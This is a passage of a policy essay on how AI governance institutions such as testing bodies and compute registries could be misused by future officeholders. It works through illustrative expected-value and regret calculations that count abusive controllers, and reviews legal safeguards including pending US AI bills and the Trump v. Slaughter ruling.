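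In early 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission's work to spy on Iraq for its own purposes, and American officials confirmed parts of the story. The inspectors had already left in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and Iraq allowed none back for almost four years. The spying gave Iraq a justification for keeping them out that other governments found hard to dismiss, though it was not Iraq's only reason, since Iraq had obstructed inspectors long before the story broke. The Security Council replaced the commission with one whose staff worked for the UN instead of being on loan from governments.

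A member state that supplied staff and equipment committed the abuse, while the commission's official mandate never changed. Anyone planning international inspections of AI computing should expect the governments that know most about the technology to lend the experts and want something in return.

### Emergency powers across countries

Lists of famous abuses cannot show how often officials abuse emergency powers, because nobody compiles lists of the emergencies in which officials behaved well. In *Emergencies: on the misuse of government powers* (2022), Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt avoid part of this problem by starting with constitutions instead of scandals, since about nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions. They compared how much power these provisions give the executive with how many people died in natural disasters, allowing for each disaster's severity.

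Disasters killed more people in countries where the constitution gave the executive more advantages in an emergency. The researchers think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to increase their own power. They also found that human rights suffered more where it was easier to declare an emergency.

The finding on deaths calls for caution because countries whose constitutions create a very strong executive may also have worse hospitals or a less competent civil service, and statistical controls rarely capture all such differences. The result on rights is easier to believe because a lower barrier to declarations would let through more unjustified ones.

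In *Autocratization by Decree* (2021), Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney studied 60 democracies between 1974 and 2016 and found that democratic decline was 75% more likely under a state of emergency. This is a relative increase, so if the chance of decline in an ordinary year were 4%, it would be 7% in an emergency year, and most emergencies would still end without lasting damage. Some of the difference may come from the wars and riots that prompted the declarations.

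### Institutions that kept to their purpose

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses since 1976. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for it, but NASA runs it because pilots did not trust the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA staff remove names before anyone else sees a report, and the FAA may not use the reports for enforcement, except for crimes and accidents. People have filed more than two million reports, and NASA says it has never revealed who sent one.

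The Census Bureau has also done much better since the war. A 1954 law forbids it to release information about identifiable people, even to other agencies, and employees who break the rule can go to prison. In 2002 and 2003 the bureau did prepare tables for customs officials showing where people of Arab ancestry lived. The figures were already public and included no names, but many Arab Americans were angry, and the bureau tightened its procedures.

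Both institutions depend on people who can stop cooperating. Pilots can keep quiet and households can lie, so managers who want good information have a practical reason to protect what they are told. Neither institution punishes anyone based on what it learns, and the aviation system does not keep the names that an abuser would want. CAISI's voluntary agreements also depend on willing cooperation, as long as developers really can withdraw. A compulsory registry depends on it less, although companies can still file late or vaguely.

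These are also favourable examples, chosen because they lasted. If politicians had quietly weakened an institution with the same features in its third year, it would be hard to find in the historical record.

### What rate the record supports

Four American and British AI instruments have existed long enough for a rough count of how often their purpose changes. Each instrument's years run to December 2026, or to its end if it ended earlier.

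| Instrument | Years in operation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| US testing institute | 3 | Change of policy, closer White House control |
| UK testing institute | 3 | Smaller change of policy |
| US reporting duty | 1 | Abolition |
| US controls on AI chip exports | 4 | Repurposing for revenue |

Counting only the export controls gives one case of repurposing in 11 years of operation, or about 9% a year. At that rate, an instrument would have about a 60% chance of being repurposed at least once within ten years. Including the two renamed institutes gives three cases and triples the rate to 27% a year, so the estimate depends heavily on how repurposing is defined.

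Chance matters even more, because one event in 11 years is too little evidence to establish the 9% annual rate. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 51% a year, which means anything from a 2% to a 99% chance over a decade.

The count also leaves out institutions that attracted less attention. The international network of AI safety institutes that governments formed in November 2024 had eight founding members besides the United States and Britain. If each had run a comparable body for two years without repurposing it, which nobody seems to have checked, the total would rise to 27 years and the rate would fall below 4%.

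Published cases can greatly overstate how often institutions are repurposed, because abuses attract more attention. Suppose 30 of 1,000 monitoring institutions have been repurposed, and historians write about 80% of those but only 1% of the rest. A reader who studies all the published cases will find 24 abuses and about ten institutions that kept to their purpose, and might conclude that 70% go wrong when the true figure is 3%. Secrecy can cause the opposite error by hiding abuses. Any survey before 2007 would have counted the case of the Secret Service's list of 79 people as good behaviour.

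Averages can also mislead, because repurposing seems to cluster in wars, emergencies and bitter political conflicts. If the risk is 1% in an ordinary year and 20% in a crisis year, ten ordinary years carry a total risk of about 10%, while nine ordinary years and one crisis year carry about 27%. Governments are building AI capacity largely for use in a crisis, so a low rate from quiet years would be poor evidence about the risk in crisis years.

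## Counting the future controller in a robustness screen

An analyst who assumes honest officials in every scenario of a robustness screen treats the chance of abuse as zero. The chance isn't zero, though the historical record is too limited to estimate it. The analyst can correct the screen without a new method, because the standard one can already include the people who will hold power later.

### Robust Decision Making

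Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes of RAND set out Robust Decision Making in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). A computer generates futures as different from one another as existing knowledge allows, and analysts identify strategies whose regret stays small across them. The computer then searches for futures in which a favoured strategy does badly, people suggest surprises that the model left out, and the analysts revise the strategy and repeat the process. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, calls this stress testing. It can show that a determined search found few futures in which a strategy fails, but it cannot prove that the strategy is best.

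Analysts sort the exercise's inputs under four letters, XLRM. In its demonstration, RAND asked which policies would keep both the economy and the environment healthy through the 21st century. The last column of the table applies the same headings to an AI testing body.

| Letter | Meaning | RAND's environmental study | An AI testing body |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, exogenous uncertainties | Factors outside the decision-makers' control | Growth rates, resilience of nature, future decision-makers | Speed of AI progress, rivalry between states, future controllers |
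| L, policy levers | Actions available now | Policies to cut pollution per unit of output | Build, build with safeguards, don't build |
| R, relationships | How the factors produce an outcome | Equations linking economy, population and environment | What each controller would do with the findings |
| M, measures | Standards for ranking outcomes | Income, lifespan, environmental quality | Disasters avoided, security, civil liberties, fair elections |

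RAND had good reason to list the information, values and capabilities of future decision-makers under X. Robust strategies are usually adaptive. People today choose a first step and expect their successors to adjust it, so the successors' choices help determine whether the strategy works. In the study, later decision-makers could be slow to notice environmental damage, or could care much more about growth than about nature. But the model did not include opponents they might punish or elections they might try to avoid.

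Adding a future with an abusive controller follows RAND's advice. RAND warns that this kind of analysis goes wrong mainly when the futures are too much alike, so including an implausible future does less damage than omitting an important one. It also says that the futures most worth adding are often those in which some strategy has a large regret. An example is a future in which a president who wants to shut down a critic's company controls a compute registry.

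A controller only partly fits the X list, because a legislature can't choose the next president but can decide whether the president may dismiss the head of an agency. The controller's aims therefore belong under X, and the legal limits on the controller under L.

### The formula

With the controller included, the value of building a piece of capacity is:

Value of building = Σ p(s) × q(c|s) × [V(build, s, c) − V(not build, s, c)]

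The sign Σ means adding up the expression over every combination of a scenario s and a controller c. The probability of scenario s is p(s), and q(c|s) is the probability that controller c is in charge if s happens. V(build, s, c) is how well things turn out in that scenario, under that controller, if the capacity exists, and V(not build, s, c) is how well they turn out if it doesn't. Subtracting the second from the first gives the difference that building makes when the scenario and controller stay the same.

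This is the usual expected value calculation with only c added. RAND is wary of using probabilities in long-term policy because people's guesses represent their knowledge badly when many uncertainties depend on one another. It accepts probabilities late in an analysis, once only a few important uncertainties remain.

An analyst also has to decide what period q covers. Suppose each presidential term has a 10% chance of bringing an abusive president, and an agency lasts for five terms. If the abuse ends with the term, q should be 10%, because abusers will on average control the agency for a tenth of its life. If the first abuser entrenches himself and never leaves, q should be about 41%, the chance that at least one of the five terms brings an abuser. Two analysts with the same opinion of politicians could therefore use very different values of q because one is thinking of favouritism and the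 other of a coup.

### An example

All the numbers in this example are invented. It has three scenarios and two controllers, and the units are arbitrary.

| Scenario | Probability | Effect of building under a restrained controller | Effect of building under an abusive controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| Racing | 0.3 | +2 | −4 |
| Crisis | 0.2 | +6 | −12 |

Under a restrained controller, the average effect is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 6, or +2.3. The same calculation for an abusive controller gives −4.1. If the probability of abuse is q in every scenario, building is worth 2.3 × (1 − q) − 4.1 × q, which is positive when q is below about 36%.

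If the legislature adds safeguards that reduce the benefit by a fifth and halve the harm, the averages become +1.84 and −2.05, and the break-even chance of abuse rises to 47%. But if the chance of abuse is below about 18%, the version without safeguards has the higher value, because the benefit lost to safeguards outweighs the harm they are likely to prevent. People who agree completely about AI can therefore disagree about safeguards because some trust future governments more than others do.

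The calculations so far assume that abuse is equally likely in every scenario, which is probably wrong, since the evidence on rates suggests that it clusters in emergencies. Suppose the chance of an abusive controller is 10% in the mild scenario, 30% in the racing scenario and 70% in a crisis. The average is 28%, and if that applied everywhere, building would be worth +0.51. With the separate figures, the mild scenario contributes +0.40, the racing scenario +0.06 and the crisis −1.32, so building is worth −0.86.

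The recommendation has reversed even though the average chance of abuse hasn't changed, because abusers now tend to be in charge when the capacity can do the most damage. A higher probability of crisis, which is a common argument for preparation, now makes building less attractive because the capacity is worth −6.6 on average in a crisis. It would make building more attractive if controllers were restrained. Someone who expects AI to cause an emergency soon therefore needs to consider who is likely to be in charge before treating that expectation as a reason to build.

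The table also favours not building by assuming that an abuser without the capacity would do no harm. But officials already hold export controls and emergency powers. If an abuser would do half the harm anyway with those powers, building changes the outcome under abuse by only −0.5, −2 and −6 in the three scenarios. With the same uneven chances of abuse, the value of building returns to about +0.19.

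RAND suggests asking how different the assumed probabilities would have to be to change the conclusion. If the chance of abuse stays at 10% in the mild scenario and 30% in the racing scenario, building the capacity breaks even when the chance in a crisis is about 46%. That figure rises to about 78% if an abuser would do half the harm even without the new capacity. A legislator who can't say whether the chance in a crisis is 60% or 70% doesn't need to decide, because building would be unjustified at either figure if all the harm depended on the new capacity, and justified at both if half would happen anyway. It would be more useful for the legislator to find out what existing law already allows an abuser to do.

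### Regret when the controller can be abusive

Savage's rule, which picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, needs no probabilities. If the screen includes only restrained controllers, building is the best choice in all three scenarios, so its largest regret is 0. The largest regret from not building is 6, in the crisis, so the rule favours building.

If the screen includes abusive controllers, building has a regret of 12 in a crisis under an abusive controller. The largest regret from not building is still 6, in a crisis where a restrained controller lacks the tools to help, so the rule now favours not building. Whoever chooses which controllers to include can therefore determine the result before anyone estimates a probability.

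This is a reason to include abusers, but also to distrust the rule, which would reject building even if the chance of an abusive controller were one in a million. RAND notes that Savage himself described this kind of fault, in which an unlikely disaster leads to a plainly unreasonable choice. If an abuser would do half the harm anyway with his existing powers, both options have a largest regret of 6 and the rule ranks them equally.

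McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance framework and software for understanding and achieving system robustness*, find that analysts have so many rules to choose from that it is difficult to know which to use. But a disagreement between two rules is useful. When expected value favours building and Savage's rule doesn't, the case for building depends on a belief that the worst combination is unlikely, and its supporters should defend that belief openly.

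### Why a party's answer depends on the next election

Politicians who vote on an agency make a similar calculation, but they may count only the benefits to their own side. *State Capacity, Conflict and Development* (2009) presents a simple version of Besley and Persson's model of state capacity, which shows how this works.

In the model, two groups each make up half the population. One governs today, and the other will take over next period with probability γ. Today's government decides whether to improve the tax system that the next government will inherit. With probability φ, the country will then need something that benefits everyone, such as defence against an invasion, and either group would spend the revenue on it. Otherwise the group in power will give all the revenue to its own members, so one unit of revenue per head will be worth 2 to each of them and nothing to anyone else.

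If α is what a unit spent on the common need is worth to each person, and α is more than 2, the expected value of a unit of future revenue to today's government is:

φ × α + (1 − φ) × (1 − γ) × 2

Raising that unit costs each taxpayer 1, so the government invests in the tax system only if the sum is greater than 1. This is guaranteed if the common need is more likely than not, or if the government has a better than even chance of staying in power. If φ is 20% and α is 3, a government with a 50% chance of losing power values future revenue at 1.4 and invests, while one with an 80% chance values it at 0.92 and does not.

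Rules that force rulers to share revenue can lead the second government to invest. In *Weak States And Steady States* (Besley, Ilzetzki and Persson, 2010), a government must give the opposition's group at least σ units for every unit it gives its own. It can keep everything if σ is 0, but if σ is 1, both groups receive the same amount whoever governs, so losing power no longer matters. With equal sharing, the government that expects to lose would value future revenue at 1.4 or more, and it would invest.

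Their model predicts three long-run results. Where rulers have to share widely, the state builds capacity and spends the proceeds on common needs. Where rulers don't have to share but seldom lose power, they also build capacity but use it to enrich their own group. Where they don't have to share and often lose power, the state remains weak. Besley, Ilzetzki and Persson (2012), in *Online Appendix for Weak States And Steady States*, find similar conditions when people can evade taxes.

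The second result is the worrying one for AI. Besley and Persson show that a government that feels secure can invest more in capacity than would be best for the whole population, and it may do so for bad reasons. A ruling party's enthusiasm for an AI agency is therefore poor evidence that it will use the agency with restraint.

The historical evidence is consistent with the model but doesn't prove it. In Britain, the Whig party dominated Parliament from 1715 to 1759, and taxes rose from 16% to 20% of national income. Across countries, Besley and Persson find that past wars and parliamentary democracy are associated with stronger state capacity today, but they don't claim that the relationship is causal. They also knew of no systematic evidence for their prediction that stability matters most where institutions protect minorities least. Mengesha instead argues that underinvestment in AI preparedness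 occurs because the benefits are spread across society, while the costs fall on the companies that have to slow down or keep resources in reserve. Both explanations could be true, but a subsidy would address only the problem Mengesha describes.

In the formula for the value of building, a party's support for an agency also depends on its chance of winning elections. Suppose each of two parties puts the chance of abuse at 5% when it controls the agency and 60% when its rival does. A party with an 80% chance of holding power estimates the overall chance of abuse at 16%, well below the 36% break-even point in the example. If its chance of holding power falls to 20%, its estimate rises to 49% and it should vote against the same agency. Both parties will probably control an institution at some point if it lasts for decades, so a voter who belongs to neither has little reason to change position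 after each election.

### Designing an agency for one's opponents

Opponents who can't stop a legislature from creating an agency can still try to make it ineffective. The political scientist Terry Moe argued in 1989 that this is normal in American government. Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of student notes on his chapter "The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure", quotes him as writing that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective."

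Moe argues that the winners know their opponents may run the agency one day, so they try to protect it from politicians. They write rigid rules into its statute, hire professionals who will resist interference, limit the number of political appointees and have judges settle disputes. They would not choose some of these features if they only wanted the agency to work well. The losers usually have enough votes to demand a compromise. They ask for rights to appeal and delay, and they want politicians to be able to intervene in the agency. Presidents then add controls of their own. Moe applied the argument to the American regulators of consumer products, workplace safety and the environment, and he thought an agency's first design usually lasts longest.

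An analyst who scores an ideal testing body may therefore be scoring one that no legislature will create. V(build, s, c) should be the value of the agency that the negotiations are likely to produce, and under a restrained controller that agency may be worth much less than its designers hope.

Moe's account also makes it hard to tell a safeguard from sabotage. A right of appeal that delays every order by six months protects a company with a dangerous model as well as one that an official is persecuting. In the example, a change that halves the harm from abuse raises the break-even chance only if it reduces the benefit by less than half. Some of the losers' demands could even increase abuse. If they obtain more political appointees to keep the agency weak, they also give a hostile president more people to direct it through.

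Parties may not always be this destructive. *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* objects that Moe's argument treats political uncertainty as fixed, even though parties' electoral prospects differ. It models politics as a game without a final round and finds conditions under which reciprocity keeps policy stable despite changes of government. A party that expects to alternate in power has some reason to leave its rival's agency alone, unless it believes it can use the agency to keep its rival from returning to power.

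A controller who tightens control over an agency may also make it less capable. Bednar (2025) argues that as presidential control over an agency increases, the agency may struggle to hire experienced experts. This would limit the harm an abuser could do with a testing body, which is useless without such experts, but it would do less to limit misuse of a chip registry, which a few clerks can read.

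### Objections to the method

Any value of q is a guess, and the short history of AI institutions is consistent with chances well above and well below the break-even point. But an analyst who leaves out the controller is also guessing a value for q, and it is the least believable one. Judging whether the true chance is above or below the break-even point is easier than estimating it.

The figure is much less reassuring when the guesses depend on one another. The same 28% average gave +0.51 or −0.86, depending on how abuse was spread across the scenarios. Analysts should therefore publish a separate chance of abuse for each scenario, even if the evidence is too weak to make any of them precise.

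Some critics will reply that every policy fails if the abuser is bad enough. If the −12 were −1,000, any plausible chance of abuse would rule out building anything, even a fire brigade. But the formula counts only the harm that building adds, so it compares a policy with the present situation. Mengesha would similarly judge coordination schemes by whether they improve on the present situation, not whether they offer guarantees.

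For that reason, an opportunist may be more important to include than the worst person imaginable. A determined tyrant with an army and a loyal legislature would create the registry himself, so having one ready would only save him some time. An opportunist would never go to that trouble but would use a registry that already existed, so he may add more to the harm from building one. A good screen would include several abusers with different degrees of determination and check that each one's behaviour is consistent with what courts, staff and rivals would allow.

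A more fundamental objection is that building capacity can change who wins power. The formula uses the same q whether or not anyone builds capacity, which is wrong if a powerful agency attracts people who want to abuse it or helps an incumbent win an election. Besley and Persson explore this problem in a model where both groups can raise armies. When the government would spend its revenue on common needs, nobody fights, because both sides would spend it the same way. When the winner can keep the revenue, there is peace if revenue is low. If it is higher, the government represses the opposition to stay in power, and if it is very high, the opposition fights back and there is civil war. More tax capacity can therefore make politics more violent by increasing the revenue the winner can keep.

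AI agencies are unlikely to start civil wars, but an analyst can still correct the calculation by using one set of probabilities for a world with the capacity and another for a world without it, then comparing the totals. In the example, if abuse is equally likely in all scenarios and an abuser without the capacity does no harm, building is worthwhile at a 28% chance of abuse, but not if building itself raises that chance above 36%. Building can also make an abusive controller less likely, for example if a testing body exposes an executive's secret control over a widely used model. Evidence on either effect is scarce, but the objection is strongest against coercive powers, which are more worth seizing than knowledge.

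Analysts may also score their political opponents as abusers. RAND reports that people can similarly manipulate the result of Savage's rule by lying about how seriously they take each future. In an expected-value calculation, an analyst at a partisan think tank could do so just by raising q when the other party is ahead in the polls.

Defining abuse by conduct would make this harder. An official who hides an adverse test result, or gives one company's secrets to another, is abusing the capacity whichever party appointed him. Analysts could also describe each controller without naming a party, then ask reviewers from both sides to estimate the chance of abuse separately. If both estimates fall on the same side of the break-even point, the disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If they don't, readers should see both estimates, because an average would conceal the dispute. These steps won't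 remove bias, because some politicians are more likely to abuse power than others, and a rule that forced analysts to score everyone equally would hide that.

### A filter, a score or a separate column

An analyst can present the results of considering misuse in three ways. The simplest is a yes-or-no filter, such as the Institute for Progress's criterion against regulators that are likely to be misused. The second is the weighted score from the formula. The third is to publish the results under restrained and abusive controllers in separate columns, with the break-even chance beside them. The table does this for three measures, using the averages from the example and invented figures for a duty to publish test results. Its last three columns show the weighted score at different chances of abuse, assuming abuse is equally likely in every scenario.

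| Measure | Restrained | Abusive | Break-even chance | Score at 10% | Score at 28% | Score at 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build without safeguards | +2.3 | −4.1 | 36% | +1.66 | +0.51 | −0.26 |
| Build with safeguards | +1.84 | −2.05 | 47% | +1.45 | +0.75 | +0.28 |
| Duty to publish only | +0.8 | −0.3 | 73% | +0.69 | +0.49 | +0.36 |

A filter that rejects measures more likely than not to be misused would pass all three measures at all three chances of abuse, even though the first does more harm than good at 40%. If the limit were lowered to 25%, the filter would reject all three at a 28% chance, including a duty to publish that can do hardly any harm. A filter leaves out how serious the misuse would be and what an official could do without the measure. Its advantage is that nobody can override it by promising larger benefits. This makes it suitable for a measure that could let someone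 end elections, because no later government could correct that mistake.

The weighted score accounts for severity and can rank the measures, but each column has a different winner. The unprotected version scores best when q is 10%, the version with safeguards when q is 28%, and the duty to publish when q is 40%. An analyst who publishes only one column has chosen the winner by choosing q, and few readers will notice.

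Separate columns leave that choice to the reader. This suits Robust Decision Making, which Lempert (2025) describes in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* as an analysis with many objectives as well as many scenarios. RAND also wants decision-makers to know, by the end of the exercise, which futures their chosen strategy treats as unimportant. A legislator who votes for the unprotected version can see from the table that she is betting that the chance of abuse is below 36%, or below about 18% if the version with safeguards was also available.

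The separate column is the best of the three for most measures, provided that it gives the harm in each scenario rather than an average that could hide a crisis. Legislators can still ignore it and may prefer a report with a single number. An official looking for ways to abuse an agency could also get ideas from it, though the officials who turned supply-chain and export laws against an AI developer in 2026 didn't need a published list.

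## Legal and institutional safeguards against repurposing

Legislators can write a law on the assumption that someone they distrust will one day administer it. *AI policy must fail gracefully*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, recommends this approach for AI. It borrows the idea from systems engineering, where a machine degrades gracefully if it keeps working after a part fails, as when an aircraft lands after losing an engine. American AI policy has relied on one part of government, the executive branch, under both Biden and Trump. The essay recommends making policy somewhat "user-agnostic", meaning that its designers should plan for when their allies are out of power.

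Its first example is an engineer who watches a model show dangerous abilities in testing but may have no clearly protected way to raise the alarm, because most whistleblower laws cover reports of lawbreaking and few federal laws cover AI. Protection often depends on a federal department, and an unfriendly one can leave a complaint unanswered. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill that the essay supports, would cover employees who reasonably believe they have found a security vulnerability or a serious danger that nobody is dealing with. Under the bill, an employee could take a retaliation complaint to a federal district court if the Department of Labor has not made a final decision within 180 days.

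The 180-day deadline stops the department from blocking a case by doing nothing. As Asterisk acknowledges, a hostile department could still issue a hasty rejection before then, but it would have to put its position on record. The delay costs the employee money, perhaps six months of salary, before a lawsuit against a very rich company.

The essay also proposes placing technical experts where the president can't fire them. Congress had such experts in its Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 to 1995, and a revived office could check claims about a model without relying on the Commerce Department or the model's developer. Politicians from both parties have supported reviving it. But Congress closed the old office by defunding it, and a majority that disliked a new office's findings could do the same.

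A more ambitious proposal would fund a network of technical staff, based at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), to help state attorneys general, state regulators and courts. According to the essay, this could pass only with a Democratic president and at least one Democratic chamber of Congress. That is a problem for a user-agnostic policy, since Republicans would probably see the network as a weapon and would one day inherit it. The essay also suggests that a crisis could bring the parties together, and cites two laws from 2021 as bipartisan. The infrastructure act was bipartisan, but the American Rescue Plan passed without any Republican votes.

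### Limits on purpose and data

A narrow statutory purpose makes it harder for an official to punish a critic under a vague heading such as national security. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in July 2026, has a fairly narrow purpose. It counts a risk as catastrophic only if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon that is not publicly available, certain crimes by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. A chatbot's criticism of the president's tariffs would not meet this definition.

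An official could try to stretch the bill's definitions. The bill allows emergency orders against an "imminent catastrophic risk", which it defines as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". Under a literal reading, a model could present such a risk today even if the disaster were years away, so "imminent" would add very little. A court might reject that reading, but the drafters could rule it out by requiring the harm, rather than the risk, to be close. An official can also use an older, looser law, as officials did against Anthropic in 2026.

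Narrow wording can delay a response only in an emergency that the drafters didn't foresee. Officials then have to ask Congress for a new law or stretch the old one, and a restrained official may do neither in time.

The bill's size thresholds involve a similar compromise. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the official in charge may raise that figure but not lower it. This prevents a president from extending the law to a small company he dislikes, but an official could still raise a threshold just enough to exempt a friend's company. A dangerous model trained with fewer operations also stays outside the law until Congress acts.

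Limits on sharing data mainly block surveillance, leaks to favoured companies and the quiet transfer of test results to the military. Their weakness is usually their exceptions. The Privacy Act of 1974 generally forbids federal agencies to disclose records about a person without consent, but it permits "routine uses" that an agency has announced and considers compatible with its reason for collecting the records, and the agency can announce new ones. Deleting records is safer, because a testing body that no longer has a whistleblower's name can't hand it over.

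These limits can do harm in a crisis. The commission that investigated the 11 September 2001 attacks found that American officials had misunderstood the rules separating intelligence from criminal investigations, and had withheld information they could lawfully have shared. Cautious staff at an AI agency might likewise withhold an urgent warning. An exception for danger to life would help, especially if an outside inspector later checked every use, but someone trying to abuse the agency's powers would claim it first.

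### Who tests, who orders and who must agree

In 1974, Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety, and split these conflicting jobs between separate agencies. An AI law can similarly separate the people who test models from those who can compel developers to act. An official who wants to stop a company's model then has to persuade someone else that it is dangerous, and cannot simply order that finding. Companies may also tell testers more if the testers cannot punish them.

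A determined controller can appoint loyalists to both bodies, cut the testers' budget or ignore them. Requiring the controller to consult the testers and publish any disagreement would make them harder to ignore. Separation takes some extra time, because one body has to explain its findings to the other, and it may require two sets of scarce experts. The Institute for Security and Technology, commenting on OpenAI's proposals for frontier AI, notes that with only about five frontier developers, government-run testing could be faster and more independent than a private industry of assessors that doesn't yet exist. Government testing can still be separate if the testers work for a different institution from the one that issues orders.

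A law can require several people to sign drastic orders. This blocks vendettas and impulsive decisions only if at least one of the other signers is willing to refuse. Suppose three officials must sign a shutdown order, and each would independently refuse an abusive one half the time. Then 12.5% of abusive orders would get through. If the president chose all three for their loyalty and each signed 95% of the time, about 86% would get through.

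The delay is the same whether or not the officials are loyal. If each official has a 90% chance of answering the phone and agreeing within an hour in a real emergency, all three will do so only 73% of the time. Two independent officials would approve 25% of abusive orders and 81% of genuine ones within the hour, so they would block more abusive orders than three loyalists and delay fewer genuine ones.

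Congress can't easily be one of the parties whose agreement is required. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress can cancel an executive decision only by passing a law, which the president can veto. But Congress can write a statute under which an order expires after a month unless Congress votes to extend it.

### Reasons, judges and expiry dates

Published reasons for an order make favouritism easier to detect, because a company can compare its treatment with a rival's. They also help judges recognise a pretext. An official can evade the requirement by classifying the reasons or using the same empty paragraph every time. Writing the reasons need not delay an order by more than a few hours. However, publishing a model's flaw before the developer has fixed it would help attackers. Security researchers often give a company 90 days to fix a flaw before they publish it,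 and a government could similarly delay the technical details while naming the model and the legal ground at once.

The FRONTIER Act protects assessment reports from freedom-of-information requests, according to PolicyRisk, which tracks legislation. That keeps developers' secrets from competitors but also makes it harder for journalists to find out whether officials treated two similar models differently.

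Fast judicial review blocks orders that have no legal basis and may deter officials from issuing them. A company that has to challenge an order after it is issued loses customers while it waits, but requiring the government to persuade a judge first shifts the risk of delay to the public. Judges can act within hours, but they tend to defer to officials on national security, and they would need neutral technical help to question a claim about a model. Officials can exploit that deference by relying on secret evidence. They can also avoid a ruling by withdrawing an order and issuing a slightly different one.

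Expiry dates are meant to keep powers from outlasting the reason they were granted. They are most useful against an official who would rather let an order continue than defend it again. But renewal can become routine. The national emergency over Iran that President Carter declared in November 1979 was still in force 45 years later because presidents kept renewing it annually. If only Congress can renew an order, the official can't extend it alone and has to win a majority vote. However, the order may then expire while Congress is still arguing and the danger is still real, or a developer may stall until it lapses.

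### Other governments, and staff who can refuse

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the frontier AI laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed. Spreading capacity across states blocks abuse by neglect, in which a government ignores a friendly company's dangerous model, and keeps any single person from controlling all the evidence. The president can't dismiss a state attorney general, and the Constitution prevents the federal government from ordering state officials to run its programmes.

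The federal government can still override state laws or attach conditions to funding. Asterisk reports that the Trump administration has sought to tie federal infrastructure funds to a state's AI rules. Spreading capacity also creates more potential abusers, and state attorneys general are mostly elected politicians who often seek higher office. If 20 of them receive confidential reports and each independently has a 3% chance of misusing them in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 46%. It may therefore be better to give many offices the power to investigate and publish, but let fewer hold the most sensitive files. Distributed authority can also slow a good policy, as the essay notes, because different governments may give a developer different instructions.

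An abusive order needs people to carry it out, so laws that protect staff from dismissal can block all four kinds of abuse. Enforcement is the weak point. US federal law requires the president to give Congress 30 days' notice, with reasons, before dismissing an inspector general, an official who investigates misconduct inside an agency. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving this notice. A judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them, partly because he could have dismissed them again after giving notice. A controller can also leave protected staff in their jobs and give the important work to someone else.

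Strong job protection makes it slower to replace incompetent staff. Employees may also use it to obstruct a policy that voters chose, and to outsiders this can look much like refusing an unlawful order.

### What *Trump v. Slaughter* takes away

For most of a century, Congress could also make an agency independent by putting it under commissioners whom the president couldn't dismiss over policy. The FTC was the leading example. Its 1914 founding act gave it five commissioners with seven-year terms, no more than three from one party, and let the president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court upheld that restriction in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the commission's two Democrats without alleging any of those faults, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, challenged her removal.

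On 29 June 2026, the Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can dismiss FTC commissioners at will. The reader who commented on Bullock's article says the ruling also means that the commission doesn't have to include both parties. The reader thinks this will make it very hard for the commission to keep expert staff and discuss regulatory ideas freely.

The decision weakens several proposals for AI. Rasser would give the leaders of his review agency fixed terms, but these offer little protection if the president can end them early. Asterisk's technical network for the states would be based in an agency that the president now controls. The Court has suggested an exception for the Federal Reserve, but in a related case in May 2025 the justices attributed the Federal Reserve's position to its unusual structure and its historical link to the first national banks, and an AI agency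 has neither.

A commissioner who fears dismissal by the president still has to follow the statute's definitions, deadlines and procedures, and a court can still overturn the commission's decision. The ruling therefore weakens safeguards written as duties less than those that depend on an official's willingness to risk dismissal.

Congress can also place experts in the legislative branch. The head of its audit office, the Government Accountability Office, serves a 15-year term and can't be removed by the president. But in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that an officer whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. Experts who work for Congress could therefore test models and publish results but could not order a developer to do anything. This would separate testing from coercion more firmly than most bills do.

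### Insulation and democratic accountability

Some people have good reason to welcome *Trump v. Slaughter*. Voters choose a president partly to change how agencies behave. An official they didn't elect and can't remove may be wrong, close to the industry or loyal to a party that lost. Somebody should have to answer to voters for how an agency uses the power to shut down a leading AI company. Protecting officials from removal can even help entrenchment, because a president who expects to lose the next election could fill a protected agency with allies who would stay for years.

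The conflict is smaller if the law protects the people who report facts from political interference and leaves decisions to elected politicians. In August 2025, Trump dismissed the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after a weak employment report and said without evidence that the figures were rigged. The dismissal gave voters less reason to trust the figures without giving them any more influence over economic policy. Similarly, an elected government can decide what to do about a dangerous AI model while an independent testing body decides whether the model passed its test.

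The division is imperfect because someone has to choose what to test, and choosing to measure political opinions can matter more than any individual result. A reasonable compromise would let ministers set the testing agenda in public but leave the methods and publication to the testers. If *Trump v. Slaughter* prevents Congress from protecting the head of the testing body from dismissal, Congress can at least require publication by a fixed date, so that suppressing a result is illegal.

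### The proposals before Congress

The simplest safeguard is to write a testing body into statute. In June, the House Science Committee advanced a bill to do this for CAISI, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If the bill became law, a president could no longer abolish the centre without Congress, though he could still redirect much of its work.

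*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three most serious AI bills: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government new power to block dangerous models.

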